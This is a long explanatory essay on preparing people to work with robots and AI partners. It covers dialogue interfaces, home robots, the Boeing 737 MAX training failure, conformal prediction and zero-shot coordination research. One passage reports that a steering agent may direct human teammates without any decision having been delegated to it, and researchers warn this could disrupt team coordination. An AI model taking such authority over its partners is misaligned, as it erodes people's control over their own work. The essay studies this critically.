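The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Southern California made the first such promise about a system called JUDI, the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface. Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2017) write in *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue* that the programme behind it aimed to let soldiers communicate with robots much as they do with other soldiers. The laboratory's *Army research enables conversational AI between Soldiers, robots* (2020) presents JUDI as a replacement for the joystick, which keeps soldiers looking down and their hands occupied.

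The researchers first needed examples of how people talk to robots. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes how 93 people explored a building through a distant robot, using a map, still pictures and text messages. They could phrase their orders however they liked. Two experimenters secretly stood in for the robot's software. One interpreted the orders and replied, and the other drove the robot with a joystick.

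Gervits, Leuski and colleagues, in *A Classification-Based Approach to Automating Human-Robot Dialogue*, used recordings of the first 20 people to replace the experimenter who interpreted orders. Their software works in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the spoken order into text.
2. A classifier estimates which words a suitable response would contain, based on past orders and the experimenters' responses to them.
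3. It scores every stored response against that estimate and picks the highest score above a threshold, choosing at random if there is a tie.
4. If the response is an action, the system passes it on for the robot to carry out and tells the user, for example, "moving". If the response is a question, such as how far to move, it asks the user. If no response reaches the threshold, it asks the user to repeat or rephrase the order.

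The classifier needed fewer than 1,000 example orders, and JUDI can recognise speech without an internet connection, which is useful in a disaster. Gervits says in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Army researchers create pioneering approach to conversational artificial intelligence* (2021) that such a system requires "limited to no training for soldiers", because speech comes naturally to them and they don't have to change what they say.

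Gervits and colleagues tested the classifier on 183 orders from three new dialogues. Depending on the training data, it chose the same response as the human experimenter for 61 to 75 per cent of them. They then examined the 45 orders on which the best version differed from the experimenter.

| How the response differed | Orders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, same effect | 8 | "Rotate 180" for "turn 180" |
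| Slightly different action | 15 | Forward 10 feet instead of 5 |
| Right or wrong depending on context | 14 | The plant in the foyer instead of the one in the dark room |
| Wrong | 7 | Back to the starting point instead of the table |
| No match | 1 | A request to rephrase |

Gervits and colleagues consider the first two groups of responses appropriate because the dialogue could continue. That is fair for a turn of 25 degrees instead of 20, but a search robot that goes five feet too far could fall down a stairwell. Seven responses were plainly wrong, which is more than two per dialogue of about 20 minutes.

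For an untrained user, the last row matters most. The system asks for a rephrased order when it finds no match, but that happened for only one of the 45. When it misunderstood an order, it usually did not detect the error, so the user would have to know in advance which orders cause trouble. The early version could not handle instructions to move from one landmark to another. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) also reports that JUDI could confuse the order of instructions, so that "go to the barrel then take a picture" might match an instruction with the steps reversed.

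The test was also too narrow to support the claim about soldiers' training. It measured whether the software chose the right response, not how quickly soldiers learned to use the robot or how well they noticed its errors. The people in the recordings were not complete beginners in the two main exercises, because each had done a training exercise first.

### From stored responses to open language

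JUDI's classifier could choose only from responses it already had, a limit that language models removed. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *From Tool to Teammate* describes work from 2024 on ConceptGraphs, which lets a robot build a three-dimensional map and label the objects in it with words. A user can ask to see everything with four wheels instead of using the label "car". When researchers showed a robot a picture of the basketball player Michael Jordan and asked for something he would play with, it found a basketball.

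Robots on sale at the time still needed a hand-held controller and a person to plan their work. ConceptGraphs was slow because the robot took several minutes to scan its surroundings and had to scan again as it moved.

Researchers on the Army project doubted that language models were ready for dangerous work. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation* says few field robots used them in 2024, because the models produced false statements and plans that a robot could not carry out. It cites SayPlan, a planner for offices and homes, which had trouble with counting and with negation, such as finding an office without cabinets. A firefighter might say "search the rooms without a chalk mark on the door" and would have no reason to expect that instruction to be harder for a robot than any other.

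By 2026 robots had also advanced on the second promise. Sunday Robotics, a Californian company, released a control model called ACT-2 for its wheeled home robot, Memo. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), the robot first learns from people who do chores while wearing sensor gloves, then practises by itself and corrects its mistakes. It successfully folded 99.1 per cent of 785 garments in homes it had never seen, humanoid.guide reports.

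Sunday then put Memo in 20 households from its waiting list. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that over several weeks in autumn 2026 the robot did 121 folding tasks and handled 1,860 garments, with no extra training for any home. It had no hardware failures and ran without remote control for 99.8 per cent of its working time. This is strong evidence that a robot can do one household task without its owner teaching it.

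The figures are less useful to an owner deciding when to check the robot's work. If each task took an hour, the remaining 0.2 per cent would be about 15 minutes. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there would have been at least five, but an owner cannot tell from a share of time exactly how many there were or what caused them. Only seven folds failed in the earlier test: three T-shirts, two pairs of leggings, one pair of trousers and one blouse. The robot attempted just 19 blouses, so its true failure rate for them could be anywhere from almost zero to 26 per cent.

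Sunday has proposed a reporting standard called Solve that would address part of this problem. Companies would specify which tasks a robot can do, what conditions they tested it in, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place. Untrained buyers need a short version of the same information.

### The people behind home robots

Several companies now sell robots to people with no technical background. In July 2026, Weave Robotics began taking orders, at $7,999 or $449 a month, for Isaac 1, which sorts laundry, makes beds and tidies rooms (PYMNTS, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). A San Francisco company offers humanoid robots as a cleaning service (Frandino, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, 2026).

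Owners can give chores by voice to 1X's NEO, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, but it cannot do every chore on its own. If NEO does not know a chore, they can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through the work (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Notebookcheck reported before the launch that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help.

People other than the owner train these robots. Euronews (2025) reported that more than 500 people across the United States were wearing Sunday's gloves to record how they handle objects. Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who may spend a whole working day repeatedly pouring one cup of coffee. This division of work is efficient because a recorded demonstration can improve every robot of the same type, while an owner's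 lesson might help only one.

Remote help has drawbacks. Notebookcheck found that many people disliked the idea of a stranger seeing into their home through the robot's cameras. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised no-go areas for NEO and software that can blur faces. Remote help also makes it harder to judge what the robot can do without it. After an expert steers NEO through loading the dishwasher, the owner may expect it to manage alone next time. A search robot could not count on remote help, since a fire may cut its radio link and nobody can book an expert for an emergency.

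### What plain speech leaves out

Users who can speak to a robot in plain language do not need to learn commands, but they still need to know where the robot fails. Plain speech can make those limits harder to discover. A console with no button for climbing stairs makes it obvious that the robot cannot climb them, but a robot that accepts any sentence gives no such clue. A user would give the same order, "Check room 4", in clear air and in thick smoke, although the robot can be trusted only when the air is clear.

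Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, say that people in any team with a software agent or robot need to understand what the machine can do. When the machine has more responsibility, people also need calibrated trust. In one of their examples, drivers mistake a lane-keeping feature for one that drives the car. They also warn that developers update these machines often, so a person may not know what changed or why. 1X advertises that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, so even an attentive owner's knowledge will go out of date. The paper bases these requirements on research about human teams and automation, not on an experiment on training.

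Webb and Hunt similarly want teams to learn beforehand where a robot may fail. They leave open whether that works best hours, days or weeks before a mission.

### Experiments on preparing users

Researchers have tested this kind of preparation in driving simulators and simulated control rooms. In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people introductory information about a self-driving car that either raised or lowered their trust in it. During a 17-minute simulated drive, each person had to take control once to avoid a collision. Those with the trust-raising introduction took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the others. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

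A short introduction can therefore have a large effect on safety, though this experiment compared two introductions and had no group that received neither. Lowering trust also had a drawback, because people given the trust-lowering introduction were more likely to overrule the car when they did not need to. An introduction that made firefighters recheck every room would have a similar drawback.

Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how the accuracy of a system's description affects trust in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Fifty-one people drove the same 56-kilometre simulated route three times over six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another a description that left out its problems, and a third a description that included problems which never occurred. Trust grew steadily in the group with the correct description,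 but fell and did not recover in the group that had not been told about the problems. A company that hides a robot's weaknesses to make it attractive may lose its customers' trust when they discover those weaknesses.

The drivers also tended to forget problems they had read about but never experienced. This is a problem for relying on a single briefing, because a crew is unlikely to experience a rare failure before it matters.

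Practice may help more than reading. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) compared drivers who had no preparation for a car's requests to take over with drivers who had read about them, practised them or done both. Preparation helped most in the first real takeover and less in a later one, which matters at a fire, where the first takeover may be the only one. The unprepared drivers reported the highest trust, both before and after using the system.

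In a control-room simulation with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of them to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. This group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only seen it work, but still did not check everything they should have.

None of these experiments used a robot teammate, and simulators carry no real danger. Still, their results all support keeping the practice at noticing a machine's mistakes. If a robot understands speech, a department can drop the lesson on commands but should keep this practice.

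### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a company treating the lack of training as a selling point. Airlines already employed thousands of pilots who flew older 737s. If regulators judged the new model similar enough, those pilots could switch to it without simulator training, which is expensive and takes them away from paying flights. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had made avoiding this training a goal of the programme. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it.

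The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could counter it with a switch on the control column, but five seconds later MCAS would push again.

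The House committee traced how information about MCAS failed to reach pilots:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.
- In 2013 Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training.
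- In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA specialists who decided on training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low-speed flight.

The FAA accepted a computer-based course with no simulator session. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

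On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS repeatedly and that the captain had countered it more than 20 times. They listed the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training among the causes. The day before the crash, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. Helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the electric power to the tail's trim motor and landed safely.

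Boeing and the FAA then sent pilots written instructions for cutting the power, but gave them no practice at handling the plane afterwards. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew correctly cut the power, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

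The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions were flawed because they reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off at the same time, including a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings. Pilots in the real aircraft had to find the cause while all of these were happening.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but required changes to the aircraft and pilot training. MCAS now compares the two sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose is too high, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. Before flying the MAX, pilots must also complete simulator training that includes handling a bad sensor and moving the tail by hand.

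### What carries over to a robot

Nearly the same commercial incentive applies here. Once a company has promised customers that they need no training, every feature that needs explaining makes the promise harder to keep. Suppose engineers give the search robot a reflex that makes it back away from intense heat, and the company doesn't mention it. An operator who orders the robot through a hot doorway will see it reverse, order it forward again, and waste minutes repeating the command because they don't know about the reflex.

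The technical comparison is weaker. MCAS ran in the background and gave pilots no explanation of its actions, while a talking robot can at least answer questions. A ground robot can usually stop safely, which gives its operator time to think. The MAX pilots had years of professional training and lacked knowledge of one function, whereas many home robot owners start with no relevant knowledge.

The 737 MAX crashes don't show that training can make up for poor design, either. A function powerful enough to crash an aircraft should not have depended on a single sensor, regardless of what the pilots knew. Better training might have saved both flights, but the redesign removed most of the danger before any pilot had to react. For a laundry robot, which typically fails by folding a blouse badly, good design and a page of plain warnings may be enough.

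### Machines that state their own limits

One reply to the case for training is that a robot could tell people about its limits when they need to know. A warning as the robot enters thick smoke may be more useful than a lesson the crew took six months earlier. JUDI's researchers wanted a robot that, when told to go to the barrel on the right, could notice that the only barrel was on the left and ask whether the user meant that one. In 2024 they knew of no system that could do this.

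*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation* points to work by Ren and others (2023) as a partial solution. Their robot uses a language model to list possible actions with a confidence score for each, and a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. Suppose the fire department tests its robot on 99 practice orders and records the confidence it gave to the correct action each time. The department wants the correct action to be on the robot's shortlist at least 90 per cent of the time. It ranks the 99 scores from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold:

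position of the threshold = (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

Suppose the 90th score is 0.25, which becomes the threshold. The robot hears "search the room on the right" and gives 0.55 to the nearer room, 0.35 to the farther one and 0.10 to a cupboard. Two options reach the threshold, so it asks which room the operator means. If the scores were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, only one option would reach it and the robot would go ahead. A department that wanted 99 per cent would have to use the lowest of the 99 scores as the threshold, so the shortlists would be longer and the robot would ask questions more often.

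JUDI's classifier also had a threshold, but it triggered a request to rephrase the order only when nothing matched. The newer method also triggers a request when too many things match, which would catch some context-dependent errors, such as those in choosing between two plants.

The 90 per cent figure holds only if real orders and conditions resemble the practice ones. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation* adds that the method assumes the robot already knows its surroundings and can carry out the plans it considers, and that neither assumption holds in disaster relief. A robot calibrated in a clean office could make mistakes with high confidence in a burning one. It also cannot report errors it cannot detect, such as missing a person hidden behind a hot pipe.

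Some limits are easier to detect. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors, and comparing their readings was enough to show that one was wrong. A search robot could likewise measure the smoke and warn the crew when it is thicker than in any trial. It could also tell a crew from another town on arrival that it has passed tests only in light smoke and may miss people near hot objects. This message takes ten seconds and requires no course, but someone must first have run the trials that revealed those limits. The message also gives the crew no practice at taking over, and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots lacked that practice even after they had read the instructions.

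## Machine partners that have never practised with their users

A crew that has never worked with a search robot may know exactly what it can do and still run into it in a doorway. Colleagues who work together every week have settled who goes first and who takes the left side of a corridor, usually without discussing it, but the crew and the robot haven't had the chance. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in games, where they can easily pair a machine with many strangers and score every attempt.

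### Joining a team without rehearsal

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues illustrated the problem with a bicycle accident. A rider falls badly in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the rider's breathing and look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and not all of them share a language. Stone and colleagues called such a group an ad hoc team and challenged researchers to build an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". One of their examples was rescue robots arriving at an earthquake site from different parts of the world.

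Designers have to build one good team member because they cannot change the others. To compare two candidates, Stone and colleagues proposed removing a random member from a team that already does a task adequately and putting each candidate in the empty place in turn. The candidate with the higher total score across many teams and tasks is the better ad hoc teammate.

Zero-shot coordination is a stricter version of the problem, in which an agent must work well with a partner it never met in training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an ad hoc teammate usually learns about its partners as they work, whereas in pure zero-shot coordination each agent has a fixed strategy and no time to revise it. Hu and colleagues also assume that the partner's designers prepared it to work with strangers. Later researchers use the term more loosely and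 often let the agent adapt during play.

### Self-play and private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains by playing a game with copies of itself. This has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. In a cooperative game, though, the agent can come to depend on habits that only its copies share.

Suppose engineers train two search robots in separate simulations. In each simulation, copies of the robot keep colliding in doorways until they learn to keep to one side. Either side works equally well, and one robot learns to keep left while the other learns to keep right. Each robot can then pass its own copies without colliding, but the two robots will collide the first time they meet in a doorway.

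Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured this effect in a game where four agents start on the same square and must each reach a different one of four destinations, which they can share out in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 with agents from other training runs, which differed only in their random starting values. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, offer the explanation that an agent in self-play meets only the situations its own play creates, so an unfamiliar partner soon leads it into one it has never seen.

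### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1 point, they can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 on average. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1:

- If both players choose among the nine levers at random, they match one time in nine and earn 1/9 × 1 = 0.11 on average.
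- If both choose the distinctive lever, they always match and earn 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, because an agent that always matches its copy would earn only 0.9 on the distinctive lever. With a stranger, however, the distinctive lever is the best choice, because picking one of the nine at random earns an average of only 0.11. It would still be the best choice if its reward were 0.2.

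Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the practice partner. In each practice game, the software randomly relabels whatever makes no difference to the score, and does so separately for each copy of the agent. An agent that favours "lever 3" then finds its copy pulling any of the nine with equal chance. Relabelling cannot disguise the lever that pays 0.9, so the agent learns to pull it. In symbols, the method looks for the strategy π that maximises

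average over all relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the team's score. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners. Self-play agents earned 1 in training and then failed to coordinate.

Other-Play depends on the game having something distinctive for players to settle on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round game in which players lose a point if they choose different levers. They see each other's first choice before making their second. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-Play allows either plan, so one player may repeat while the other switches.

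People often solve such problems by looking at each other. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five, none of them special. They gave each agent a map of its partner's attention and seven chances to point before the final choice. These agents picked the same card as an unfamiliar partner more often than agents trained with Other-Play alone. A search robot could offer a similar cue by turning its camera towards the room it is about to enter. It would have more trouble reading a firefighter's attention, because the agents received that information as data, while a robot would have to infer it from a masked head in smoke.

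### Language models and "natural" conventions

People also coordinate through shared associations. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark. Other-Play is designed to ignore such associations, but language models have learned many of them from text.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

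Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, took the safe option of removing the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with an unfamiliar partner.

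Performance improved when every agent received the same written principles for coordination. In the animal game, the models then consistently chose the safe option and earned 5. Rival robot makers could agree on written principles without revealing how their robots work, but a firefighter who joined the team would need to know the principles too.

### Overcooked

Most research on unfamiliar partners uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the usual research version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup for 20 points. The passages are narrow, so the cooks easily block each other. In a layout called Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything, so they must pass items across a counter.

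Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained some agents by self-play and others to work with a model that imitated recorded human play. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model of a human player, they did significantly worse than the agents trained with such a model. The pattern was the same but weaker when the agents played with real people.

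Training on human play requires recordings of people doing each task, which are expensive to collect, so many later researchers have tried to do without them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked. Almost all of them test the agent with new partners in kitchens where it has already trained.

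### Training with varied partners

The most common substitute for human recordings is a varied population of simulated partners. A widely used version, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Engineers train several agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. They save copies from early, middle and late in the training, which stand in for partners of different skill.
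3. They freeze all these copies and train a new agent to work with partners drawn from the collection.

The population helps only to the extent that it covers the ways people might play. In the game with four destinations, fictitious co-play raised the score with separately trained partners from 77 to 236, still far below 990. Kang and colleagues got more variety by penalising simulated partners for entering certain states of the game, which pushed them into different routes. Agents trained with these partners scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with agents from other runs. Those other agents were trained by the same method, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with partners as different as people.

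Training with varied partners can also make an agent too accommodating. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that each simulated partner usually sticks to one way of working. An agent trained with such partners learns to follow whatever its partner does, however inefficient, because it has never worked with one that could change.

### Working out what kind of partner it is

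An agent can instead try to identify its partner's habits during play. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, trained a neural network on recorded games between simulated cooks to compress each style of play into a few numbers, then grouped similar styles into types. They then trained a single agent to respond well to each type. During a game, the agent predicts what a partner of each type would do next and gives more weight to the types that best match the partner's actual moves.

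Suppose the partner is one of two types, a cook who fetches onions or a cook who fetches dishes, and the agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. The partner walks to the onions, which the onion type does with probability 0.8 and the dish type with probability 0.2. In a simple version of the method, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After ten such moves, the odds are about a million to one in favour of the onion type. If the partner then switches to dishes, it will take ten moves toward the dishes to make the weights even again.

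Li and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called fixed share, which redistributes part of the weight equally after every move:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K

Here K is the number of types and α is the share redistributed. With K = 2 and α = 0.1, the weight of 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77. No weight can fall below 0.05, and after ten onion moves, two dish moves are enough for the dish type to lead. When Li and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version of the agent without this redistribution failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

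The method can recognise only the types it has learned. When a partner does something new, it responds as it would to the nearest known type, and that response may be poor. Identifying types also did not help in every case. With simulated partners in Forced Coordination, a simpler agent trained on the same population scored 79, while the new agent scored 57. Li and colleagues suspect that many of the simulated partners were so ineffective that the new agent learned little from them.

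### Steering the team

Following a partner is the wrong response if the partner could easily do better. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a cook joining a professional kitchen, who can fit in with the existing division of work or suggest a better one if the others have the skills for it. To train an agent to make this choice, they added simulated partners who could follow some conventions but not others. The agent had to probe what each partner could do before leading or following. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues explored a similar idea earlier in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (2013), in which a better-informed agent tries to influence its partner for the benefit of both.

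Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, developed a method that also works with two people and one machine. They first trained several simulated teams, rewarding an agent when its action made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. An agent might earn this reward by putting an onion where a teammate can reach it. They also tried rewarding handovers directly, but this worked badly because some agents passed items back and forth without making soup.

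A second network estimates how closely the current game resembles each simulated team. The method multiplies each resemblance by that team's quality and adds up the results. Suppose a game looks 30 per cent like a team with quality 1 and 70 per cent like a team with quality 0.2. Its estimated quality is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If those resemblances are 60 and 40 per cent ten moves later, the estimate rises to 0.68. During training, the agent earns half the increase, 0.12, on top of its points for cooking.

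A robot that steers its human partners, rather than following them, raises a question of authority. A search robot that waits outside a room to make a firefighter take the other side of the corridor is directing the search, though nobody has delegated that decision to it. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could disrupt coordination between the people on a team, or push them into patterns that are efficient but unwelcome.

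### Results with human players

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to handle both unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar partners. They first trained a population of agents across thousands of computer-generated kitchens, then trained the new agent with that population in varied kitchens. The new agent also practised predicting what would happen next, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. This agent, the type-identifying agent and the steering agent have all played with people who had never played with them before.

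| Study | Players | Compared with | Effect on team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, November 2025 | 119 people, one per game | Two agents trained on simulated partners | Higher than both (p = 0.003 overall) |
| Sheng and Paleja, May 2026 | 10 people alone and 10 pairs | Two agents trained on varied partners | 16 and 45 per cent higher in one kitchen for people alone; 10 and 13 per cent higher in one kitchen for pairs |
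| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | 73 people, one per game | Five other agents | Significantly higher than all five across two kitchens |

The gain in Li and colleagues' study was modest. They report no standardised effect size, but their test statistic, F(2, 166) = 5.76, implies that the choice of machine partner accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, after removing consistent differences between people. It also implies that only about 86 of the 119 people remained in this analysis after the researchers excluded inactive players.

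Sheng and Paleja compared the steering agent with two others in three kitchens and at two team sizes, which gave twelve comparisons. Four were statistically significant: both for people playing alone in one kitchen, and both for pairs in a different kitchen. For pairs, the average score was 479 with the steering agent, compared with 435 and 423 with the other two. The study had only ten teams of each size, so it could easily have missed real differences in the other kitchens. The results are good evidence that steering can help a mixed team, but not that it usually does.

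Zhang and colleagues set their agent the hardest test, because it had never trained in the two kitchens that people played in, while four of its five rivals had. It still scored highest. In 100 other new kitchens, where the agents played with machine partners, those that had each learned a single kitchen failed. Zhang and colleagues report significance tests for the human games but no standardised effect size, so their gain is hard to compare with the others.

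None of the three agents was tested against another, so these studies do not establish which is best. Sheng and Paleja left Li and colleagues' agent out of their comparison because it chose among ready-made high-level actions, whereas their own agent had to choose each step.

### What a score leaves out

A team can score well with a partner that people dislike. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) found this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. People played with a rule-based agent and with a learned agent trained by Other-Play, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork.

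Hu and colleagues had reported, from preliminary tests, that Other-Play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did. Both results can be true, because a strategy can avoid private conventions and still be hard for a person to follow, and people need a teammate to be predictable as well as skilled. The rule-based agent's strategy may have been easier to work out from its hints. The experiment compared only one agent of each kind, so it does not show that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones in general.

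Players viewed the newer agents more favourably. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they rated the top-scoring agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than its rivals, and said it got in their way less. Li and colleagues' agent earned more trust than the simpler of its two rivals. But in Sheng and Paleja's games with two people and a machine, players trusted the other person more than any of the machines.

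A team's score also does not show which partner adapted. If a player learns to stay out of a clumsy agent's way, the score rises even though the agent has not improved. Average scores can also hide rare failures. An agent that blocks the only passage in one game out of fifty lowers the average only slightly, but the same behaviour in a burning building could kill someone.

### How far games predict physical work

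None of these studies used a physical robot, and the games were easier than real work in several ways. Li and colleagues slowed their agents down because people make three or four moves a second in a game that allows ten. Sheng and Paleja made the game wait until everyone had moved. Zhang and colleagues used new kitchens but kept the same rules and recipe, whereas a robot at a fire may face an unfamiliar task as well as an unfamiliar building.

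The games made coordination harder in one respect, because Sheng and Paleja banned talking and players had to infer each other's plans from movement alone. A firefighter who can say "I'll take the left side" removes much of the uncertainty these agents learned to handle. The results are therefore most relevant when the radio fails or nobody has time to speak.

In physical work, a partner may also be unable to do a task rather than choosing not to do it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose human partner leaves the robot to carry a bulky object. The person may have a plan or may be unable to lift the object, and the robot should divide the next job differently in each case.

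Their method starts with a guess about what the partner can do, simulates how the team would have behaved if the guess were right, and compares the simulation with what happened. It then applies the best estimate to new tasks. They tested it on 225 recorded Overcooked games by 15 people. The estimates improved substantially when the method compared each game with several plausible plans instead of a single best one, because people rarely follow the best plan exactly. No participant worked with an agent that used these estimates, so their effect on teamwork is unknown.

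The amount of practice required is a further obstacle. Each of Zhang and colleagues' agents trained for 3 billion steps. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need about nine and a half years of continuous practice, so engineers have to train it in simulation. The simulated partners would then need to behave like firefighters, who crawl, tire and change their minds when they hear a shout.

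Hayler and colleagues argue that success in simple games is necessary but not sufficient for real coordination. On that view, games are useful mainly for ruling machines out. If a robot's software cannot coordinate with a stranger in a simple kitchen game, the robot is unlikely to coordinate with one in a smoky corridor.

A fire department could get better evidence by running the swap test that Stone and colleagues proposed. It would take several crews that already complete a search drill in reasonable time, replace one searcher in each with a robot, and then repeat the drill with a rival robot. The crews should be new to both robots, and half should start with one robot and half with the other, because people improve at a drill by repeating it. Observers could also count near-collisions and rooms searched twice, and ask each crew which robot it would take into a real fire.

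## Whether human-machine teams perform better, and whether "teammate" is the right word

A swap test can show a fire department which of two robots fits its crews better, but not whether either robot is worth having. To find that out, the department has to compare the team with its members working alone. Researchers call it human augmentation when the team outperforms the person alone, and synergy, a harder standard to meet, when it outperforms both the person and the machine working alone.

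Suppose a searcher working alone judges 80 of 100 rooms correctly, a robot alone judges 90 correctly, and the two together judge 85 correctly. The robot's maker could truthfully advertise that it improves crews' results, but the department would get more correct reports by sending the robot in alone. The comparison with the robot alone matters less where law or safety requires a person to take part, because the department can't use the robot alone there.

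### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average − comparison's average) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

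They also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the team scored 5 points higher.

Human-machine teams clearly outperformed people working alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the person or the machine was better alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, teams would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

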